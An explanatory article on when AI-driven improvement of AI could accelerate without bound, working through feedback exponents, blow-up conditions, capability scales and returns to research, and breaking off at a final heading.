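# When AI progress could run away: the conditions on compute, data, energy and training methods

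## What runaway AI growth means and what feeds it

Runaway AI growth is a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve the means of building AI systems, each improvement speeds up the next, and capability (how well AI systems perform across many tasks, on some stated scale) rises ever faster. It is also called recursive self-improvement, an intelligence explosion or the singularity, though writers don't always use these terms in the same sense. The idea dates from the 1960s, but parts of the process are now everyday practice at AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 its AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. Claude also runs experiments toward goals that people set. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 coding agents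 (models that use tools to work through a task in many steps) in the company's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on such practices, including training models on data that models generate.

Whether this process would continue without limit or speed up for a time and then stop depends mainly on how much faster research goes with a better AI system and how much harder each further improvement is to find. Both can be measured, at least in principle.

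### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for runaway AI growth in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued that such a machine could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, on organism.earth, reproduces the passage.

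The premise is that each machine can design a better one, but the conclusion also depends on how much better the new machine is and how long it takes to design. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, that successor designs one 5% better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine designs a better one, as Good required, but capability never rises more than about 21% above its starting point. If every generation is instead 10% better than the last and takes a year to design, capability compounds at a steady 10% a year.

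An explosion needs something more, such as gains that do not shrink as design time falls. If the first design takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many generations fit into ten years (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10), and capability passes every finite level before the ten years end. Good gave no reason to expect this pattern over the other two. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or another input to research runs short.

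### Four claims under one name

Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Other writers apply the term to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which, as Cunningham and colleagues remark, could cover almost every technology in human history. To avoid the confusion they define four terms:

- Feedback loop: the outputs of a system today return as its inputs tomorrow. In the case of AI, AI contributes to its own improvement.
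- Automatability of research and development: AI can make technical improvements on its own that at least equal those of human researchers, at the same cost.
- Self-sustaining acceleration: AI systems are enough to make progress in capability speed up, with no growth in inputs from outside the loop such as human labour or training compute.
- Intelligence explosion: capability goes to infinity in finite time. Mathematicians call this kind of growth finite-time blow-up.

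AI already contributes to its own improvement, but AI research is not yet fully automated. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figures, in which its agents complete, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours. The agents manage 79% of the checks on training runs but fail at three quarters of the complex coding tasks for software that serves models. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Humans also audit the outcome in nearly all the work that Chen and colleagues surveyed, while an automatic signal guides the improvement.

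The part that people still do can slow research more than its share of the work suggests. If AI did 80% of a research job instantly and the other 20% took as long as before, the whole job would go only five times as fast. This limit is called Amdahl's law. Anthropic ran into it when Claude was producing so much code that human review became a bottleneck. Even if AI could do all of the research, full automation might not follow at once, because slow adoption or regulation could keep people in their jobs.

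Full automation does not guarantee acceleration. Suppose AI does all the research in a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. If each doubling takes three times as much research work as the one before, the doubled workforce needs 1.5 times as long to achieve it, so progress slows even though no human work is delaying it. Acceleration can also begin before full automation, because the definition of self-sustaining acceleration holds human labour constant but does not require it to be zero.

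AI progress may speed up simply because companies hire more people and buy more chips, so an observed speed-up does not by itself establish that the acceleration is self-sustaining. For example, EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported that the research nonprofit METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, but that the cause was uncertain.

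Growth can accelerate forever without capability ever becoming infinite. If the growth rate is 10% this year, 11% next year and keeps rising by one percentage point a year, capability is still finite at every date. In practice, the feedback is also likely to weaken. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of chip software that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, which AI may improve very quickly but only by a factor of two. They use the term "growth spurt" for a self-sustaining acceleration that later dies away. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) similarly expect frictions in any finite natural system to bend such growth into an S-shaped curve long before it becomes infinite. When a growth equation gives infinite capability at a particular date, this is therefore best read as a sign that the equation must fail before then, and the practical question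 is how far capability gets first.

### Compute, data, energy and training methods

AI developers turn four inputs into capability, and AI can add to each of them.

Researchers measure compute, or computing power, in arithmetic operations. Genewein and colleagues say that AI systems have already produced circuit optimisations for production chips. A better circuit performs more operations with the same silicon.

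A model learns from data such as text, images, recorded actions, and problems with their solutions. A model can write many solutions to a mathematics problem, a program can discard the wrong ones, and the next model can train on the rest. Chen and colleagues found that this kind of self-training works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they cannot.

Energy here means the electricity that runs and cools the chips. AI adds to the supply mainly when revenue from AI services pays for power plants and grid connections. Software that does the same job in half the operations also lets the existing supply support roughly twice as much work.

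Training methods determine how much capability a given amount of compute and data yields. They include the design of the model, the procedure that adjusts it during training, and the code that runs on the chips. Anthropic tests each new model on the same task, making a small training program run as fast as possible while still passing its correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. These speed-ups depend heavily on how inefficient the original program was, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speed-ups of real training runs, but they can be compared between models and with a person because the task is the same.

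These additions work on very different timescales. A company can adopt a faster training program within days on chips it already owns, but a power station takes years to build. Much of the debate is therefore about the *software loop*, in which better AI does more AI research and so produces better AI while computing power stays fixed. In the *investment loop*, better AI earns or attracts money that buys chips, power and data for its successors. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

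### The units of the argument

AI companies use compute in three ways. Training compute is used for the final run that produces a model for use. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas, mostly through training runs whose results the company doesn't release. Inference compute runs finished models, whether they are answering a customer or doing research. An AI system doing research therefore needs inference compute to generate ideas and experiment compute to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with experiments taking the other 90%.

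Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, so it doubles when the compute needed halves. By one simple measure from Cunningham and colleagues, the efficiency of training a model to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a company trains a new model with twice as many operations as its last one and methods three times as efficient, the new model has six times the effective compute. Genewein and colleagues make a similar calculation for AI hardware as a whole. They estimate that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute, investment grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year. Both calculations assume that a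 better method helps by the same factor at every scale of training, which some evidence contradicts.

Elasticity is the percentage change in an output that results from a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs fixed. If 1% more research effort makes efficiency improve 0.5% faster, the elasticity is 0.5. If the elasticity stays at 0.5, doubling the effort makes progress only about 41% faster (2^0.5 ≈ 1.41), and doubling the speed of progress takes four times the effort.

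The elasticities along a feedback loop multiply. If 1% more algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 0.8%, and 1% more capability makes research 0.5% faster, then 1% more efficiency makes research 0.4% faster (0.8 × 0.5). A low elasticity at any step therefore weakens the whole loop. Cunningham and colleagues use this product to measure a loop's strength, and in their growth equation the combined strength of all the loops must exceed one for acceleration to sustain itself.

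### How the Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability

Measuring the growth of AI capability requires a scale that still works when models outgrow the tests. Individual benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) often can't provide one, because they stop distinguishing between models once most models score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to the *Overview* of the index by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The technique comes from educational testing, where examiners must compare pupils who sat different papers. If an old model and a newer one take the same easy test, and the newer one and the latest take the same hard test, all three models and both tests can be placed on one scale because the newer model took both tests.

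Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the expected score of a model on a benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply it separates models whose capability is near D. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three sets of numbers together from the scores alone, without using training dates or compute. It then sets the scale, which has no maximum, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) is at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) is at 150.

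A one-point rise in ECI does not correspond to a fixed change in test scores. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A rise in ECI from 140 to 150 lifts the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

It is more useful to translate ECI points into compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the ECI rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.72). If efficiency gains count the same as extra compute, one point, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, corresponds to about 17% more effective compute. Doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points, and increasing it tenfold adds about 15.

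Gains on the index can also be expressed as time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year on the original scale. That is 13 to 16 ECI points a year, depending on which release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is used as the anchor, so at the 2025 pace one point represented three to four weeks of progress.

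The other common measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with 50% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a 5-point gain on its index corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched.

A single number hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Developers can also inflate the index by tuning their models to well-known tests. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the more basic objection that benchmark data may only rank models, in which case they can't show how much better one model is than another, or whether progress is accelerating. The ECI is somewhat more informative than a ranking, since it closely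 tracks the logarithm of the time horizon (Ho and colleagues report an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). But the shape of the growth still depends on the scale chosen. A steady 15 points a year is a straight line on the ECI. Cunningham and colleagues define capability in their calculations as e raised to the power of the ECI, and on that scale the same progress multiplies capability by more than three million each year.

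Algorithmic efficiency largely avoids this problem. To test whether a new method reaches an old model's level with half the compute, researchers only need to know whether the two models are equally good, which a ranking can establish. The growth rate of efficiency is therefore a more reliable place to look for self-sustaining acceleration than the slope of any capability index.

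## The mathematical threshold for growth without bound

Many mathematical models of runaway AI growth start from one equation:

dI/dt = a × I^p

Here I is the level of capability, dI/dt is the speed at which it rises, and a is a constant that sets the pace. The feedback exponent p is the elasticity of the speed with respect to the level, so 1% more capability makes improvement about p% faster. Inputs from outside the loop, such as human researchers, stay fixed and are part of a. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that economists like this form because varying p alone can produce slow, exponential or explosive growth.

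### Three regimes

Dividing both sides by I gives the growth rate, a × I^(p−1). This rate falls as capability rises if p is below 1, stays at a if p equals 1, and rises with capability if p is above 1.

To find capability at each date, divide both sides by I^p instead and integrate over time. For any p other than 1, the result is:

I(t) = [I(0)^(1−p) + (1−p) × a × t]^(1/(1−p))

When p is below 1, the bracket grows steadily and capability rises as a power of time, which is slower than any exponential. When p equals 1, the solution is the exponential I(0) × e^(at). When p is above 1, the term with t is negative, so the bracket shrinks. The power outside the bracket is negative too, so capability becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero. This is finite-time blow-up, and it happens at time:

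T = I(0)^(1−p) / (a(p−1))

Suppose capability starts at 1 and a is 0.5 per year, so all three regimes begin with a growth rate of 50% per year.

| Years | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 32 |
| 9 | 24.8 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

The infinity comes from shrinking doubling times. With p = 1, every doubling takes 1.39 years. With p = 0.8, the first takes 1.49 years, the second 1.71 and the third 1.96. With p = 1.2, the first takes 1.29 years and each later one takes 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years, as infinitely many machine generations did in the example of shrinking design times.

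The blow-up date depends heavily on how far p exceeds 1. With p = 1.1 it moves from year 10 to year 20, and with p = 1.01 to year 200. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who worked through such cases with algebra software, writes in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) that the singularity recedes as the exponent approaches 1 but never goes away. For a long time, though, growth with an exponent of 1.01 is hardly different from exponential growth. In the example, capability reaches 169 after ten years, against 148 for the exponential.

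### Telling the regimes apart

After two years, the three curves have reached 2.5, 2.7 and 3.1. The explosive curve is only 12% above the exponential one, even though a fifth of the time until it becomes infinite has already passed.

In practice the curves are even harder to distinguish, because nobody knows a in advance. An exponential with a = 0.56 also reaches 3.1 after two years, and after one year it differs from the p = 1.2 curve by only 3%. A researcher whose capability measurements are off by 5% could not tell which curve is right. By year five the difference is obvious, with the exponential at 16 and the p = 1.2 curve at 32, but half the time to blow-up has passed.

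A longer record helps only if the same law continues to hold. In *Doomsday*, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted this equation to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They assumed that people who can communicate help each other survive, so a larger population grows at a faster rate. The fit gave an exponent of about 2.01, with a typical error of 7%, and put the blow-up in late 2026, plus or minus 5.5 years. They also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30.

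The population did not become infinite on 13 November. The formula had failed long before then: it gives about 27 billion people for 2020, when the real number was below 8 billion. In *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko finds that population did follow a path towards a singularity from about 1700, but left it in the 21st century. He now expects a peak around 2030. So an exponent far above 1 and a good fit over many centuries were not enough to show that growth would continue in the same way.

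### The Osgood test

Real feedback need not follow a power law. In the more general equation dI/dt = f(I), the function f gives the speed of improvement at each level of capability. There is a simple way to find out whether such an equation blows up. A small gain dI takes a time of dI/f(I), so the time needed to climb all the way to infinity is the sum of these small times:

T = ∫ dI / f(I), from I(0) to infinity

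If this integral diverges (has no finite value), capability cannot become infinite in finite time, so there is no blow-up. If the integral is finite, its value is the time at which capability becomes infinite. *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (2026) gives this test, called the Osgood test, as a necessary and sufficient condition for blow-up. For the power law with p above 1, the integral gives the formula for T above. The speed f must also stay positive, because capability stops rising at any level where f falls to zero.

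The integral runs over every level up to infinity, so fast improvement at high levels can make up for slow improvement at low ones, and vice versa. Ord concludes that measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the rest of the function.

It is tempting to replace the integral with a simpler rule, that blow-up occurs whenever the exponent is above 1 at every moment. This rule is wrong, as the following equation shows:

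dK/dt = K × ln K

If dK/dt = K ln K, the local feedback exponent is 1 + 1/ln K, which is above 1 for every K greater than 1. Starting from K = e (about 2.72), with time in years, the solution is the double exponential K = e^(e^t). K reaches 15 after one year, about 1,600 after two and more than 500 million after three. After five years it has 65 digits. K is still finite at every date, because the time needed to reach a given K is the integral of dK/(K ln K), which is ln(ln K) and grows without limit, though extremely slowly. The local exponent starts at 2, drops to 1.37, 1.14 and 1.05 over the first three years, and approaches 1 too quickly for K to become infinite in finite time.

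If the logarithm is squared, so that dK/dt = K × (ln K)², K becomes infinite after exactly one year. The local exponent is now 1 + 2/ln K, which again falls towards 1. When K is one billion, the two equations have local exponents of 1.05 and 1.10. No realistic measurement of capability would be precise enough to distinguish them, even though K is about to become infinite under the second equation and never does under the first.

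Blow-up is certain if the exponent stays above 1 by some fixed margin, however small, at all higher levels. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, requires such a margin in his definition of a software-driven explosion. The definition excludes a temporary rise in the growth rate and a growth rate that settles at a constant.

Ord illustrates how the K ln K equation could arise with a population of K AI researchers, each of whom becomes slightly more productive as the population grows, in proportion to ln K, because they learn from each other's work. Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, prefers a similar equation in *SingularityisNear Appendix*. He attributes the logarithm to a network effect, and finds it hard to imagine infinite knowledge arising from finite matter and energy. Ord considers the range of such equations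 narrow, because a little duplicated work, or ideas becoming slightly harder to find, would push growth out of it.

### Feedback that arrives in steps

The equations so far assume that each tiny improvement speeds up the next one immediately, but AI developers usually have to finish and release a model before it can help with its successor. If improvements in the p = 1.2 example feed back only once a year, each year's gain is 0.5 × I^1.2, where I is capability at the start of the year. Capability after ten years is then about 370 instead of infinite. It also stays finite at every later date, because each of the finitely many steps adds a finite amount. Shorter steps follow the smooth curve for longer, but no fixed step length produces blow-up.

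Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the *generation time*. He proves that such a model can blow up only if the generation times add up to a finite total and capability grows without bound over infinitely many generations. Generation times of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on add up to 4 years. Generation times of 1 year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on also shrink to zero, but their sum grows without limit, so there is no blow-up however much each generation adds.

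In the power-law equation, any growth that stays faster than exponential by a fixed margin leads to blow-up, but in the step model a minimum generation time prevents blow-up even if growth is faster than exponential. Ord thinks a minimum is very likely, because designing better pretraining takes months, and the loops that take seconds, such as rewriting the software around a fixed model, cover only a small part of what makes a better AI researcher. He suggests that AI companies report their generation times. This would be a useful addition to capability scores, which can rise whether or not the loop is getting shorter.

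### A proposed test on company data

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, try to turn the blow-up condition into a test on figures that operators already record, such as electric power, bandwidth, dataset sizes and benchmark scores. Their speed of improvement depends on current capability and on a combined effort, to which compute, data, energy and algorithmic efficiency all contribute. Since capability can raise each of these, they add up the loops into one total exponent:

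p = q + γξ + αu_C + βu_D + εu_E

The terms have the following meanings:

- q is the direct effect, or the percentage by which 1% more capability speeds up improvement when effort stays the same.
- γξ is the algorithmic loop. A 1% rise in capability raises efficiency by ξ%, and each 1% of efficiency raises effort by γ%.
- αu_C, βu_D and εu_E are the same kind of product for compute, data and energy. For example, u_C is the percentage by which compute grows when capability rises by 1%, and α is the effect of 1% more compute on effort.

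Suppose q is zero, the algorithmic loop contributes 0.4, compute 0.3, data 0.15 and energy 0.1. The total is 0.95, so growth is slower than exponential. If compute then responds more strongly to capability and its term rises to 0.4, the total becomes 1.05. With the earlier starting values, capability in the model now becomes infinite after 40 years. No single loop comes near 1, so a study of just one would miss the threshold. The sum is the most useful part of the framework, but its terms may be hard to measure separately. For instance, compute and electricity use rise together in a data centre, so the records may not show how much each contributes. In the framework, limits on power and bandwidth are caps on effort.

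Jafari and colleagues estimate p as the slope of the logarithm of the speed of improvement against the logarithm of capability, over a moving window of time. They count the estimate as evidence for the explosive regime if it exceeds 1 by more than the statistical error and no physical limit is holding improvement back.

Suppose the true exponent is 1.2 and the measured speeds scatter by about 30% around the true ones. Under their formula, the test needs about 135 independent measurements over the first two years of the earlier example, when capability only triples, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the exponent exceeds 1, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Over the first five years, when capability rises 32-fold, it needs about 14. Measuring more often does not solve the problem, because at a growth rate of 50% a year, capability rises by only about 1% a week, and an error of 3% in each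 weekly score would exceed the difference between two scores.

The slope also does not show what causes growth. In a company where AI contributes nothing to research, the speed of improvement might depend only on spending, which investors increase at a continuous rate of 50% a year. Capability would then follow the same exponential curve as in the p = 1 regime, and the estimated slope would be 1 without any feedback. If that growth rate rose over time, the slope would exceed 1. The resource terms in the total exponent have the same weakness, because they reflect inputs that rose alongside capability, including some that would have risen anyway. Jafari and colleagues list estimating causal effects as future work.

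They also want the test to certify safety. They regard blow-up as ruled out if the estimated exponent does not significantly exceed 1 and a measured upper limit on the speed of improvement satisfies the Osgood condition. But when the true exponent is 1.2, a small sample will often fail to show that it exceeds 1. The safety claim therefore depends on the upper limit, which has to hold at all capability levels up to infinity, and no finite record can verify that.

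The case studies have another problem. Jafari and colleagues say they will cover scenarios with capped power, saturating data and heavy investment, but they work through only the investment scenario. In that scenario, capital grows so fast that it becomes infinite at a finite date, and compute grows with it. The constant a in the growth equation becomes a function of time, a(t), which also goes to infinity at that date. They conclude that capability blows up if p, which here covers only the direct and algorithmic terms, is above 1, and stays finite otherwise.

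The second conclusion contradicts their assumption that the total of a(t) up to that date is infinite. A simple case with p = 1 is dI/dt = I/(10 − t). If capability starts at 1, the solution is 10/(10 − t), which is 2 after five years, 10 after nine and infinite after ten. The general formula in *A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations* (2010) gives the same answer. Under that formula, capability becomes infinite when the total of a(t) reaches the Osgood integral, and both are infinite here. Capability can stay finite only if the total is finite, which requires improvement to respond weakly enough to compute. An exponent of 1 or less is therefore reassuring only when the inputs from outside the equation stay finite.

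The paper's main theorem has a smaller error. If the growth law applies only above some threshold, the theorem's upper bound on the blow-up date is negative. With a starting value of 1, a threshold of 2 and the earlier values of a and p, the bound is minus 1.3 years. The basic result is still correct when the law holds from the start.

### The exponent depends on the capability scale

The most serious problem with the test is that the exponent p changes with the scale on which researchers express capability. Jafari and colleagues claim that p stays the same for any choice of benchmark weights and any rescaling of the individual error rates that preserves their order. Three simple changes of scale show that this kind of invariance fails.

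Taking logarithms has the largest effect. If capability grows exponentially (p = 1), its logarithm rises by a constant 0.5 a year, so the exponent on the logarithmic scale is 0. The explosive case, p = 1.2, is more worrying. Its exponent on the logarithmic scale starts at 0 and reaches 1 only after 6.3 years, so the test would put capability in the safe regime for nearly two thirds of the time to blow-up.

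Even adding a constant to I changes the exponent. If a company records I + 1 instead of I, the exponent for exponential growth starts at 2 and falls towards 1 as I grows and the constant matters less. If it records I − 0.5, the exponent starts at 0.5. Jafari and colleagues treat all such shifts as equivalent and then set capability to zero at a reference date, but their test uses the logarithm of capability, which is undefined at zero.

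Raising capability to a power is less of a problem, because the exponent changes but stays on the same side of 1. Replacing I with I² turns an exponent of 1.2 into 1.1, and replacing it with the square root of I turns it into 1.4. Because the level of technology has "no natural units", Tadepalli bases the conditions in his model on ratios of elasticities, which stay the same when the units change in this way.

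The choice of scale also matters in practice. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly. An Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. The same progress is therefore linear in Elo and exponential in strength. Similarly, steady progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index has an exponent of 0 on the index itself and 1 on the exponential version of it. Genewein and colleagues also leave open whether exponential growth in effective compute will bring linear growth in capability, exponential growth or something in between.

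### A score that cannot become infinite

The capability score that Jafari and colleagues recommend creates a different difficulty. For each benchmark they take the model's error and an irreducible error, a floor that no model can get below. The score is the weighted average of the logarithms of how many times each error has fallen since the reference date. With a single benchmark:

I = ln(error at the reference date / error now)

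Suppose the error was 20% at the reference date and the floor is 2%. A model with a 10% error scores 0.69, and one with a 5% error scores 1.39. A perfect model, at the floor, scores ln(10), or 2.30. No model can score higher, so the score I can never go to infinity. The same holds for any number of benchmarks, because the maximum is then a weighted average of such logarithms. The condition for blow-up, that the speed stays above a × I^p at all higher levels, therefore cannot hold on this scale. Jafari and colleagues also define a singularity as an infinite speed of improvement at a finite level, which a bounded score would permit, but their main theorem is about scores that grow without limit.

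If researchers set the floor at zero, the score could become infinite, but this would only mean that a model had stopped making errors on a fixed set of tests. Ord describes a similar case in which engineers measure capability by the average time between failures, which becomes infinite at 100% reliability without any paradox. He borrows the term *coordinate singularity* from physics for an infinity that disappears under a better choice of scale. METR's time horizon could also become infinite if a model completed every task of the tested kind, however long, with perfect reliability. Such a model might still be worse than a person at learning from a few examples.

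### What remains of the threshold

A change of scale preserves blow-up if the new scale is finite wherever the old one is and grows without bound when the old one does. If capability becomes infinite in year ten on the old scale, it also does so in year ten on the new one. Taking logarithms, raising to a positive power and adding a constant all meet these conditions. A percentage score does not, because an infinite level on the old scale may correspond to 100% on the new one.

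In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) gives an example in which computers produce all new knowledge, at a rate equal to their speed, and their speed is e raised to the power of the knowledge so far. If knowledge starts at 0 and speed at 1, both become infinite after one unit of time. The exponent for speed is always 2, while the exponent for knowledge starts at 0 and rises without limit. The early exponents alone would suggest that speed becomes infinite and knowledge does not, but the Osgood integral gives the same finite time for both. Moravec adds that the path might at first "be mistaken for exponential".

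Whether progress is accelerating depends on the scale used to measure capability. The growth rate of the p = 1 path is constant when capability is I, but it falls when capability is ln I and rises when capability is I + 1. A claim that AI progress is accelerating is therefore incomplete without a stated scale. This is less of a problem for algorithmic efficiency, because its fixed zero point rules out arbitrary shifts or logarithms. But Ord warns that unlimited efficiency might not bring unlimited ability, since current training methods may fail on tasks with no clear way to grade the answers.

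## AI that improves AI software: when returns to research exceed one

One way to estimate the feedback exponent is to derive it from how research works. In the software loop, two effects pull against each other. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but each further improvement is harder to find. Economists weigh such effects with a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software. Slightly rearranged, the model is:

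dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × R^λ

A is software efficiency, or how much a fixed stock of chips can do with the current software. R is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the pace. The two exponents describe the research itself:

- λ is the return to extra effort. With λ = 0.6, 1% more effort makes progress 0.6% faster. The gain is usually less than 1%, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.
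- β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, 1% more efficiency lowers the growth rate of efficiency by 0.5% if effort stays the same.

### From human researchers to AI researchers

While people do all the research, efficiency can grow at a steady rate only if the workforce keeps growing. With β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 29%. Restoring the earlier rate takes 1.8 times as much research effort if λ is 0.6, and 2.4 times as much if λ is 0.4.

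Now suppose AI does all the research. Each doubling of software efficiency lets the chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. Twice the effort is more than enough if λ is 0.6 but too little if λ is 0.4. Putting A in place of R gives:

dA/dt = a × A^(1+λ−β)

This is the power-law equation again, with a feedback exponent p of 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, which is the same as:

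r = λ/β > 1

The ratio r is called the *returns to research*. When research effort grows exponentially, r is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the time needed for the next one by 2^(β−λ). With β = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, ten doublings (a 1,024-fold improvement) take 3.7 years, compared with five years at a constant pace. Infinitely many doublings would fit into about 7.5 years, or 15 times the length of the first. With λ = 0.4, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before. Ten doublings then take seven years, and efficiency stays finite at every date.

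The value of r determines whether the loop accelerates, but the pace also depends on λ. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives an example in which the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 63% as long as the one before. This corresponds to r = 3 and λ = 1, and efficiency becomes infinite after about 80 days. With the same r but λ = 0.5, each doubling takes 79% as long as the one before, and efficiency becomes infinite after nearly five months.

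### The condition with capability in the loop

The step from A to R hides two assumptions: that better software makes AI more capable, and that more capable AI adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues give each its own elasticity. The speed of improvement then depends on efficiency directly, with an elasticity of 1 − β, and through research effort, with an elasticity of λ times the two new ones. Acceleration requires the total to exceed 1. Subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β gives:

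r × (elasticity of research effort to capability) × (elasticity of capability to efficiency) > 1

If the last two terms multiply to 1, as they do when doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers, the condition is again r > 1. With the values from the earlier feedback loop example, 0.5 and 0.8, the product is 0.4, so r would have to exceed 2.5.

This condition does not depend on the scale used to measure capability. If a new scale halves the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency, it doubles the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability, so their product stays the same. This removes the worst problem with estimating a feedback exponent from benchmark scores, which is that their scale is arbitrary.

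Only the capabilities that help with AI research contribute to this feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while AI improves much more slowly at other economically useful work.

The response of research effort to capability is the hardest of the three terms to measure, partly because nobody knows how the work of many copies of one model compares with that of the same number of people. In their 2026 calibration, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that this response is still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration.

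*Rebooting the singularity*, a paper Davidson co-wrote to answer philosophical critics of the idea of runaway growth, takes the number of AI researchers as proportional to effective compute. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic objected that copies of a model are identical, while each human researcher brings different ideas and training. Davidson's co-author replied with a thought experiment about Ava, a talented researcher whom a company can duplicate. The copies can retrain and develop their own ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring people must accept less and less talented ones. The critic accepted that a few copies would raise output roughly in proportion, but expected diminishing returns after that, because a company staffed only by Avas would be a "groupthink factory" in which everyone shared her blind spots.

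The disagreement matters because the estimates of r are not far above 1. If r is 1.4 but 1% more copies add only 0.7% to research effort, the product is 1.4 × 0.7 = 0.98, and the loop no longer accelerates.

### Measuring r from growth rates

The returns to research can be estimated before AI does all the research. If efficiency grows at a constant rate, the rising difficulty of finding ideas must exactly cancel the effect of rising effort. In the Jones model this means that β times the growth rate of efficiency equals λ times the growth rate of effort, so:

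r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

For example, if efficiency doubles every 9 months and research effort every 13, r is 13/9, or about 1.4.

Research effort includes computing power as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if companies spend efficiently, the growth rate of effort is the average of the growth rates of its inputs, weighted by spending. Suppose a company spends a third of its research budget on staff, which grow at a continuous rate of 60% a year, and the rest on compute, which grows at 120%. Effort then grows at 100%. If efficiency grows at 110%, r is 110/100, or 1.1. An analyst who counted only the staff would get 110/60, or about 1.8.

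This method depends on two important assumptions. The first is that AI effort has the same effect on progress as human effort, so we can use a record of human research to predict what AI research would do. The second is steady growth, which Cunningham and colleagues do not expect to continue if the feedback becomes strong.

### Ideas get harder to find

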